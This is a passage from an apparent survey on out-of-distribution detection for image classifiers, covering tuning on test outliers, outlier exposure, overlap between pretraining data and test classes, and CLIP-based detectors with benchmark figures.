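Δ_t is the shift from the average ID image to the average image in outlier dataset t, with the feature space rescaled by the covariance. θ_t is the angle between this shift and the average shift for the other outlier datasets. If all outlier datasets shifted in the same direction, cos θ_t would be 1 and a detector fitted on some of them would lose no separation on the others. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it, so a detector fitted on inputs that reveal class identity loses more than half of its separation on a new dataset.

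Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation. The formula assumes that ID images and outliers have the same covariance, and it applies to neural-network detectors only by analogy.

Lee and Kang did not rerun ODIN or the original Mahalanobis detector. Both detectors fit only a few numbers, so the rows for one constant and for 13 summary scores are probably a better guide to their inflation than the last row. On CIFAR-100, the inflation in those two rows is 1.5 and 4.8 points, which is enough to change the order of detectors on many leaderboards.

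### The case for OOD validation sets

For the table, Lee and Kang tuned the one constant on samples of the test dataset. They also tried choosing it once, on OpenOOD's validation dataset, and using that value on every test dataset. The average inflation was then −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that tuning a single setting on a separate OOD validation set is sound practice, but that the evidence does not extend to anything more flexible.

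The validation and test data in these experiments were not fully separate, because the designated validation dataset was also one of the test datasets (OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100). The CIFAR-100 average also hides differences between architectures, since inflation was −1.2 points for one and 0.5 for another. The constant brought little benefit, with AUROCs of 89.40% and 80.74%, within 0.3 points of those for VarRatio, which has no constant to choose.

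Tuning without outliers would be cleaner, but nobody has a dependable substitute for them. Tuning the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images worked well on some pairs and badly on others. Lee and Kang tried a recent method that retrains the classifier on subsets of its own classes and treats the remaining classes as outliers. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, and the selected setting varied about tenfold depending on how the classes were divided.

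A larger variety of validation outliers helps. When Lee and Kang fitted the unsorted class distances on one other outlier dataset, the held-out AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 67.0%, and with five it was 76.1%. The AUROC was still rising when they ran out of datasets, but it never reached VarRatio's 80.84%.

Tuning on the test outliers is legitimate when the outliers are known in advance. A factory that wants to catch a known kind of camera fault can collect examples and train on them, and the within-dataset AUROC is then the right estimate. Researchers in domain generalisation, a related field that studies classifiers on new kinds of data, call any choice based on the test data "oracle selection" and ask authors to disclose it. Lee and Kang note that OOD detection has not adopted this rule.

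## What does training on auxiliary outliers prove?

Tuning a detector on outliers usually adjusts only a few numbers, while outlier exposure (OE) trains the whole classifier to be uncertain about outliers. Researchers take these outliers from an auxiliary dataset that they keep separate from the test outliers. What a good test result proves depends on how different the auxiliary outliers are from the test outliers.

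### The training objective

Hendrycks and colleagues add one term to the usual classification loss:

L = E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_aux[−(1/K) · Σ_i log p_i(x′)]

Here x is an ID image with label y, x′ is an image from the auxiliary dataset, K is the number of classes, and E is an average over a dataset. The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. The weight λ is 0.5 for images.

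With ten classes, the second term behaves like this:

| Output for an outlier | MSP | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for one class, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.91 | 4.15 |
| 0.55 for one class, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.55 | 2.76 |
| 0.10 for every class | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The derivative of this loss with respect to logit i is p_i − 1/10. In the first row, training therefore pushes the top logit down with a strength of 0.81 and each of the other nine up with a strength of 0.09. The derivatives reach zero when all ten logits are equal. The MSP is then 0.10, the lowest possible value for ten classes, so the softmax score flags the image easily.

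Both loss terms train the same network, which can satisfy both only by learning features that differ between the ID images and the auxiliary ones. The loss does not determine whether these features are signs of unfamiliar objects, which would also help detect other outliers, or peculiarities of the auxiliary dataset, which would not.

*AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target shrinks the gaps between the classifier's outputs too much, which limits how far ID images and outliers can separate. It instead takes each outlier's target from the classifier's own logits, softened by a learned temperature. An outlier image of a leopard could then keep a higher probability for "cat" than for "truck". The advantage over ordinary OE may be small when the outliers are far from every known class, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform anyway.

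### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32-pixel web images, as the auxiliary dataset for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, they used the full ImageNet database of about 22,000 classes. They trained most of the classifiers normally and then fine-tuned them with the new loss, usually for 10 epochs (passes through the ID training data). They chose λ with artificial validation outliers, such as noise, averages of two ID images, and ID images cut into 16 pieces and shuffled.

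The table gives averages over ten runs and all test outliers, using the softmax score. OOD is the positive class for FPR95.

| ID dataset | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, OE | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
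| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start worked even better, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%, but it takes longer.

The averages combine large improvements on some outlier test sets with small ones on others. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 were computer-generated noise or blobs, and on those the mean FPR95 fell from 50% to 14%. On the five sets of photographs, it fell only from 70% to 53%. With CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, the AUROC barely rose, from 75.4% to 75.7%. For the Places365 classifier, it rose only from 61.5% to 63.1% when the test outliers were 69 kinds of scene that Places365 lacks.

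But OE did help with some near outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%.

A classifier trained with OE should give outliers a uniform output, not just a low top probability, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tried scoring images by how close the whole output was to uniform. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 further, from 38.5% to 33.3%.

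### Which auxiliary outliers work

The variety of auxiliary outliers seems to matter more than their quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. Ten classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and adding more classes barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, hardly improved on the baseline. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the team could use as few as 50,000 images with almost no drop in performance.

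Artificial outliers worked poorly. When the auxiliary images were ordinary pictures with added noise, the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise but was no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested an earlier method that trains the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces synthetic images near the boundary of the known classes. The method's creators had tuned a new network for each test dataset, but Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all of them. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but worsened the FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers brought the AUROC to 97.2% and the FPR95 to 11.8%.

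The method also partly repaired density models, which tend to give plain images such as house numbers too high a likelihood. For these, the added loss is

max{0, n + NLL(x) − NLL(x′)}

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and n is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier x′ is less likely than the ID image x by a margin of n. This loss produced PixelCNN++'s rise in AUROC from 15.8% to 75.8% on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The order of the two datasets was now mostly right, but catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 87% of the CIFAR-10 images.

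### Disjoint images and disjoint classes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the auxiliary dataset as disjoint from the test data and conclude that the learned skill transfers to unseen kinds of outlier. Their best evidence comes from the SVHN classifier. After training with web photographs as outliers, it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of house numbers when catching 95% of a set of icons and emojis, compared with 11.4% for the baseline. The auxiliary and test images have little in common, so the network must have learned something fairly general. But the task was easy, since the baseline already had an AUROC of 96.4%.

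The CIFAR results are more open to dispute because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from the auxiliary data, but other pictures of the same things, collected the same way, almost certainly remained. If a classifier trains on some pictures of leopards as outliers and is tested on others, the test partly measures ordinary supervised recognition.

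Overlap cannot explain all the results, however. The auxiliary data probably also contained CIFAR-10 classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, yet the CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at flagging CIFAR-10 images. This may be because the auxiliary data also included many pictures of CIFAR-100's own classes, so the loss trained the classifier to be uncertain about things it had to recognise.

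Researchers who want to repeat the original experiments can no longer get an official copy of the auxiliary data. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported racist and misogynistic labels in it. A common replacement is 300K Random Images, a much smaller set drawn from the same collection. The smaller size should not matter much, given how well 50,000 images had worked.

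OpenOOD v1.5 has a stricter rule, under which the outliers used for training and those used for testing must have no classes in common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD broke it. The overlap, they write, had turned detection into a "trivial supervised classification problem". For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they built a new auxiliary dataset called TIN-597:

1. They started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.
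2. They removed the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the test datasets, leaving 800.
3. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to find and remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, leaving 597.

The auxiliary outliers for ImageNet-200 come from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues provide none for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to avoid overlap with the test datasets and knew of no method trained on outliers that had succeeded on that dataset.

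Test images can contain objects from the auxiliary classes even when the two class lists do not overlap. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in the Hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, one of the test datasets for ImageNet-200, often show ImageNet-1K objects. Many of those objects probably belong to the 800 classes in the auxiliary data. They are still outliers for an ImageNet-200 classifier, but OE would have trained on their classes.

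### Results under the stricter rule

The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 for OE and the softmax baseline, averaged over three training runs.

| ID dataset | Near, baseline | Near, OE | Far, baseline | Far, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

On CIFAR-100, OE had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods, about seven points above the largest logit. On far outliers it still beat the baseline, but Generalized ODIN (85.67%) and the nearest-neighbour score (82.40%) did better without any training outliers. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD gain shrank to 1.5 points, and OE was slightly worse than the baseline on far outliers.

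Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. The near group for CIFAR-100 consists of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and TIN-597 comes from the same source as Tiny ImageNet. OE's mean AUROC of 88.3% on this group supports their explanation. If its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 76%, as in 2018, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have been close to 100%. That would suggest that the network had learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs, regardless of what they showed.

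The class-disjoint rule is therefore incomplete, since two datasets can have different classes and still share a source. Lee and Kang's inflation figures don't apply to OE, because they studied scores fitted to already trained classifiers. Their remedy would still apply, and would require keeping both the classes and the source of the test outliers out of training.

Training on outliers also does not always improve detection. OpenOOD v1.5 includes three other methods that train on the same auxiliary data. On near outliers for CIFAR-100, two of them, MCD (77.07%) and UDG (78.02%), did worse than the softmax baseline.

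### Does the advantage fade on larger benchmarks?

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) trained classifiers with different auxiliary datasets, including 300K Random Images and YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million photographs. The first row below gives the mean AUROC over six outlier datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. In the other rows, the classifiers trained on only some of CIFAR-10's classes. All figures use the softmax score.

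| Test outliers | No outliers in training | 300K Random Images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 93.8% | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |

Training on either auxiliary dataset improved detection of outliers from datasets other than CIFAR. When the outliers came from the CIFAR datasets, training on 300K Random Images still helped a lot, but training on YFCC15M made detection worse than ordinary training did.

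Wang and colleagues then tested ResNet-50 classifiers on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Each cell gives the AUROC on the Easy outliers, then on the Hard outliers, with the largest logit as the score.

| Auxiliary outliers | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% / 75.1% | 88.3% / 79.3% | 94.0% / 82.2% | 90.7% / 82.6% |
| Places | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 88.4% / 79.2% |
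| YFCC15M | 79.4% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 70.3% | 84.0% / 71.3% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

They conclude that OE struggles at scale. This fits most of the table, but scene photographs from Places helped slightly on ImageNet, by far the largest of the four benchmarks. OE did the most harm on birds, cars and aircraft, where the outliers to be detected differ from the known classes only in fine detail. Training on even a large set of general photographs teaches a classifier little about telling one bird species from another, so the kind of outlier may matter more than the size of the benchmark.

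Wang and colleagues attribute the results to how closely the auxiliary data resemble the test outliers. They measured the average distance in feature space from each test outlier to its nearest neighbours in the auxiliary dataset, and AUROC fell as this distance grew.

This is a correlation, and another kind of closeness could produce the same pattern. 300K Random Images comes from the same collection as CIFAR, so it is close to the ID images as well as to the test outliers. A network can't easily separate it from CIFAR by sharpness or compression and has to learn from the content. With YFCC15M, such superficial differences may be enough to separate the two datasets, but they wouldn't help the network detect an unfamiliar class from CIFAR itself. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found in their text experiments that detection improved significantly when they processed the auxiliary data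 to look more like the ID data. They suggested that the network otherwise learns easy cues.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need auxiliary data that resemble the ID images in style but share no classes with the test outliers.

### Newer outlier-trained methods

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares OE with newer detectors. Their method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in feature space, one that describes ID images well and one that describes the auxiliary outliers well. It flags an image as OOD if the outlier set describes the image better. Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers, is the Mahalanobis detector with every feature vector scaled to length one. FPR95 is computed here with ID as the positive class.

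| Detector | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 52.2% | 90.6% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 19.6% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 88.1% |
| OE | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

Ordinary OE was better than Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10 but clearly worse on ImageNet-1K, which fits the pattern that the advantage of training on outliers shrinks at larger scale. RecOE shows that such training can still help on ImageNet-1K. Its gain over Mahalanobis++ came from near outliers, where its AUROC was 88.5% against 81.5%. On far outliers, its AUROC was about a point lower.

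In the ImageNet comparison, the softmax baseline and Mahalanobis++ used a network with 68.7% accuracy, while fine-tuning with OE or RecOE raised accuracy to about 76%. Some of the improvement in detection could therefore come from further training on ordinary ImageNet images. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of RecOE that leaves the network unchanged and learns only the two sets of directions. Its AUROC was 88.2%, almost the same as Mahalanobis++ on the same network, but its FPR95 was lower, at 46.8%.

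Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary data for CIFAR-10, but Yang and colleagues had found that it contains many images of CIFAR-10's classes. Unless Shen and colleagues removed those images, the loss trained the network to be confident about CIFAR-10's dogs and uncertain about Tiny ImageNet's dogs, and it could do both only by recognising which dataset an image came from. The ranking of RecOE and ordinary OE also depends on the auxiliary outliers and the metric. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers, RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, below ordinary OE's 85.8%, though its FPR95 was still better.

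### When suitable outliers are scarce

A developer who knows what the outliers will look like can train a classifier to recognise them as a separate class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of plant-disease classifiers, does this by adding a sixth output to a five-class network. The paper describes the result as an upper bound of sorts on what is achievable when the outliers are known and labelled in advance. OE keeps the original five outputs and aims to generalise to outliers that nobody has collected. If the test outliers closely match the auxiliary data, the test comes closer to measuring detection of known outliers than generalisation to new ones.

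Many developers have neither option. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in factory machines from their sound. Recordings of working machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, so a developer may have only a few recordings of faulty machines to train on, and the next fault may not sound like any of them.

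## What counts as unseen for a model pretrained on web data?

Pretraining can accidentally train a network on outliers, as outlier exposure does deliberately. Developers build many recent classifiers by taking a network trained on ImageNet-21K (the full ImageNet database) or on captioned pictures from the web and adapting it to a smaller set of classes. The pretraining data probably included many pictures of leopards, even if a test later treats leopards as outliers.

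Galil et al. and Vaze et al. both took their outliers for ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-21K, so a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already trained on the outlier classes, and probably on the same images.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines ID and OOD by the classes of the task, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. A leopard is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier even if the network saw thousands of leopards during pretraining. This definition suits a user who wants to reject anything outside a fixed list of classes. But a good result on such a test does not show how the network would respond to something absent from its pretraining data.

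### A large gain from pretraining

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-100, and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 85%. Their best vision transformer reached 96.2% with the Mahalanobis detector and 92.1% with the softmax baseline. When the Mahalanobis detector was set to catch 95% of the outliers, it also wrongly flagged 19% of the CIFAR-100 images.

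Some of the remaining errors came from mislabelled images in the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most in-distribution included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector correctly accepted both images.

Fort and colleagues also tried the reverse task by hand, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture with CIFAR-100, and reached an AUROC of about 96%. Their best transformer reached 98.5% on the same pair of datasets. The comparison probably favours the network, because the people gave only yes-or-no answers, while a detector can also raise its AUROC by ranking the doubtful cases well.

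In another experiment, Fort and colleagues gave the detector a few labelled images from each outlier class in the test set. They trained a small classifier on the transformer's features, with one output for each of the 100 ID classes and 10 outlier classes, and used the total probability of the outlier classes as the OOD score. The AUROC rose to 98.7% with one image per outlier class and to 99.5% with ten.

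This measures recognition of known outliers, so the 98.7% is not fairly comparable with the scores of detectors that had no outlier examples. Ten images were enough, which suggests that the network's features already separated most of the classes.

### How much does the overlap explain?

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier work, that pretrained networks may do well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 partly because many of the outlier classes are also in ImageNet-21K. The same objection applies with the datasets reversed. Fort and colleagues' comparison of network designs gives a partial answer, since all the networks they fine-tuned came with ImageNet-21K pretraining:

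| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, larger ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ResNet and transformer hybrid | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The smallest network scored below the earlier record of 85% AUROC, despite the same exposure to the outlier classes. Exposure is therefore not enough for a high score, but it could still be necessary. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain a transformer without the overlapping classes and repeat the test.

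Labels during pretraining also seem to matter. A transformer pretrained without labels had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels and fine-tuned to about the same accuracy. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision. Learning the outlier classes by name may have helped, but labels for all the other classes may also have improved the features.

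Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the objection more directly with NINCO. They found that 55 of its 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21K. If the benefit of pretraining came mainly from having seen the outlier classes, it should be much smaller on the other nine. The table, calculated from their results, shows by how many percentage points ImageNet-21K pretraining reduced FPR95 (ID positive) for four network designs. A negative number means pretraining made detection worse.

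| Network | Softmax, 9 new classes | Softmax, 55 overlapping | Mahalanobis, 9 new classes | Mahalanobis, 55 overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| Swin Transformer | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |

With the softmax score, pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes in this pair of networks and in the three others that allow the comparison. With the Mahalanobis detector, it helped more on the new classes in six of the seven pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that overlap makes no substantial difference. That seems right for the overall benefit of pretraining, although the softmax results are consistent with a modest effect. Nine classes are also few, and they may differ in difficulty from the other 55.

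A class can be hard to detect as out-of-distribution even if the network learned it during pretraining. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Yet the best detector on NINCO, whose network was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 98% of them as in-distribution. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, which includes sea lions but not fur seals, does not train the network to distinguish the two.

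### Detection with class names

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. Its image encoder and text encoder turn images and text into vectors of the same length, and training brings each image's vector close to the vector of its paired text. To build a classifier, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the prompt whose vector is closest to the image's. This needs no ID training images. But CLIP will pick one of the prompts for any image, a risk that *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes as "blind predictions".

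Ming and colleagues' detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), starts with the cosine similarity between the image vector v and each prompt vector t_i:

s_i = (v · t_i) / (|v| · |t_i|)

It then applies a softmax with temperature τ, usually 1, and takes the largest value. With higher scores meaning more likely OOD, this is

S(x) = −max_i exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

Suppose the classes are dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog has similarities of (0.28, 0.20, 0.18) to these classes, and an outlier has (0.28, 0.27, 0.26). The highest similarity is the same for both, so it cannot separate them. With a temperature of 1, the largest softmax value is 0.354 for the dog and 0.337 for the outlier, so MCM ranks the outlier as more likely to be out-of-distribution. At this temperature, the score depends mostly on how far the highest similarity exceeds the others, as in ODIN.

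Ming and colleagues observe that outliers tend to be about equally similar to all the classes. They prove that MCM accepts no more outliers than a detector that applies its own threshold to the highest similarity, provided that the temperature is high enough and an outlier's other similarities are close enough together.

With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, MCM had an average AUROC of 91.5% on subsets of iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, but many images in the Places and Textures sets show ImageNet-1K classes. A detector that scored those images like ID images but was otherwise perfect would average at most about 89%, even if SUN contained no such images. MCM's average is higher, so it must have given high OOD scores to many images that contain known objects. This may be reasonable when the object is small or in the background, but part of the 91.5% then comes from rejecting images that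 a strict test would count as ID.

### What does the detector know about the outliers?

Before MCM, Fort and colleagues had used CLIP in a way that requires the names of the outlier classes. They applied the softmax to the ID and outlier names together, and used the total probability of the outlier names as the OOD score. The results were:

| ID dataset | Outliers | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, with outlier names |
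|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.9% | 99.9% |

For SVHN, the single word "number" was enough. The first two rows have the same AUROC with outlier names because they use the same images and the same 110 names, with only the in-distribution and outlier roles reversed.

The added words help only if they are informative. When Fort and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 names with "the opposite of" followed by each CIFAR-100 name, the AUROC fell to 61.4%, below the 69.5% obtained with the ID names alone. The gain to 94.7% with the CIFAR-10 names therefore depends on knowing what the outliers are, which a user who expects unknown objects does not know.

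Negative labels are meant to give a detector a similar benefit without knowledge of the outliers. The detector adds many words for things outside the ID classes, such as "volcano" and "violin" for a classifier of pets, and flags an image when it assigns too much of the probability to these words. The words do not have to match the outlier exactly, since a picture of a cello may be closer to "violin" than to any pet.

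Methods differ in where they get negative information. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) cites several, including CLIPN, which trains CLIP to recognise when a description does not apply, and AdaNeg, which adapts its negative examples to the test images it receives. A fixed list of negative words is the easiest source to check, but if it comes from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's class names, it may contain the exact names of the test outliers.

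| Detector | ID information | Information about outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis | Labelled images | None beyond pretraining |
| The same features with a few outliers | Labelled images | Labelled images of the test classes |
| CLIP with outlier names | Class names | Names of the test classes |
| CLIP with a fixed list of negative labels | Class names | General words, which may include the test classes |
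| CLIP with MCM | Class names | None beyond pretraining |

Papers often call the CLIP methods "zero-shot", but the term does not specify what a detector knows about the outliers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* defines it as using no ID images, which allows extra training on an auxiliary dataset. A paper should also state any outlier images or names its method uses.

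### Does the kind of pretraining matter?

Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers on OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet-1K benchmark, all using vision transformers of the same size: an ordinary supervised classifier, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large set of unlabeled images. For the linear probe, they kept DINOv2's features fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K.

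CLIP was substantially better than the supervised classifier on far outliers, but had no clear advantage on near ones. The DINOv2 probe was better than the supervised classifier on both groups, and also more accurate on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues caution that they could test CLIP only with simple scores, because most existing detectors do not work with it. They suspect that better-suited detectors would improve its results.

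CLIP's results on NINCO were worse. With MCM, the mean AUROC was 74.9% for a base-sized CLIP and 81.1% for a large one. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the softmax baseline reached 81.5%, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 95.0% with the Mahalanobis detector. One likely reason is that zero-shot CLIP often confuses ImageNet's own classes. The two CLIP models classified only 66.6% and 74.3% of ID images correctly.

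Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet-1K fixed its poor classification accuracy but only partly fixed its poor out-of-distribution detection. The table compares vision transformers of the same size on NINCO, using the RMDS detector. FPR95 is computed with in-distribution images as the positive class.

| Pretraining, before ImageNet-1K | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 31.2% |
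| ImageNet-21K, with the DeiT3 training recipe | 86.7% | 48.8% |
| CLIP | 86.6% | 50.5% |
| CLIP, then 12,000 ImageNet classes | 87.2% | 47.3% |

The four pretrained networks differ by little more than a point in accuracy, but by 19 points in FPR95. Two of them were pretrained on the same dataset. Pretraining data alone is therefore not enough to predict how well a network will detect outliers, because the training recipe also changes the features.

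### Finding outliers outside the pretraining data

Harder benchmarks may not solve the overlap problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional benchmarks are saturated and introduces three new ones. ImageNet-X has more difficult semantic shifts, ImageNet-FS-X adds covariate shifts, and Wilds-FS-X extends the tests to real-world datasets. Recent CLIP-based detectors struggled on all three to varying degrees, and none was consistently the best. These tests make it easier to tell detectors apart, but a difficult outlier class can still be common on the web.

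When the pretraining dataset has a known list of classes, researchers can choose outlier classes that are not on it. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they tested the largest logit on networks that recognise several objects in one image. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so the team picked 20 outlier classes that were in neither that dataset nor the ID datasets. *CONCLAD* (2024) applies the same rule to most of its new classes, which include plants and satellite images, but makes an exception for CIFAR-100 because that dataset is widely used.

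Even when the pretraining data has a class list, the list is an imperfect guide to what the model has seen. NINCO took 35 of its classes from Species, a dataset meant to exclude everything in ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that at least 26 of those 35 overlap with ImageNet-21K. CLIP has no class list, so checking whether a class is unseen would require searching hundreds of millions of images and captions.

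Another option is to choose outliers by date, as in the bacterial DNA benchmark that Fort and colleagues used. The ID classes are ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, the validation outliers are 60 kinds discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers are 60 kinds discovered later. They pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences from the ID classes and validation outliers, but not the test outliers. With the Mahalanobis detector, its AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network without pretraining. The architecture also changed, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result shows that a pretrained network can do better on outliers that were absent from its pretraining data.

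An equivalent test for images would need things that did not exist or that nobody had photographed when the pretraining data was collected, such as new products or newly discovered species. New photographs of familiar things, such as leopards, would not qualify. Researchers would also have to keep replacing the outliers, because pictures of them would soon appear on the web and in the training data of later models.

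## Should a detector flag familiar objects that look different?

Choosing outliers that appeared after pretraining assumes that an outlier is an image of an unfamiliar class, which not all researchers accept. Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs of dogs and cars correctly labels a blurred photograph of a dog, but labels a pencil drawing of a dog as a car and a photograph of a horse as a dog.

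Nearly everyone would want a detector to flag the horse. Whether it should flag the two dogs depends on how one defines the task. The table also includes an ordinary photograph of a dog that the classifier misclassifies.

| Image | Classifier's label | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog | Dog | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Drawn dog | Car | Accept | Flag | Flag |
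| Horse | Dog | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Ordinary dog | Car | Accept | Accept | Flag |

### Three definitions of the task

OOD detection usually means detecting new classes. In the first OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues say that in image classification "distribution" should refer to the distribution of labels, so an image is OOD only if its label is new. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the blurred dog: a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call it unknown, and a system usually withholds the classifier's answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging the dog would throw away a correct answer.

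The drawn dog counts as ID only because the benchmark goes by lists of classes. The general wording in these two papers doesn't quite lead to that result. Yang and colleagues also describe outliers as images to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and a classifier that mistakes a drawn dog for a car evidently cannot generalise to it. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition compares probability distributions, so drawings would be OOD if every training image is a photograph.

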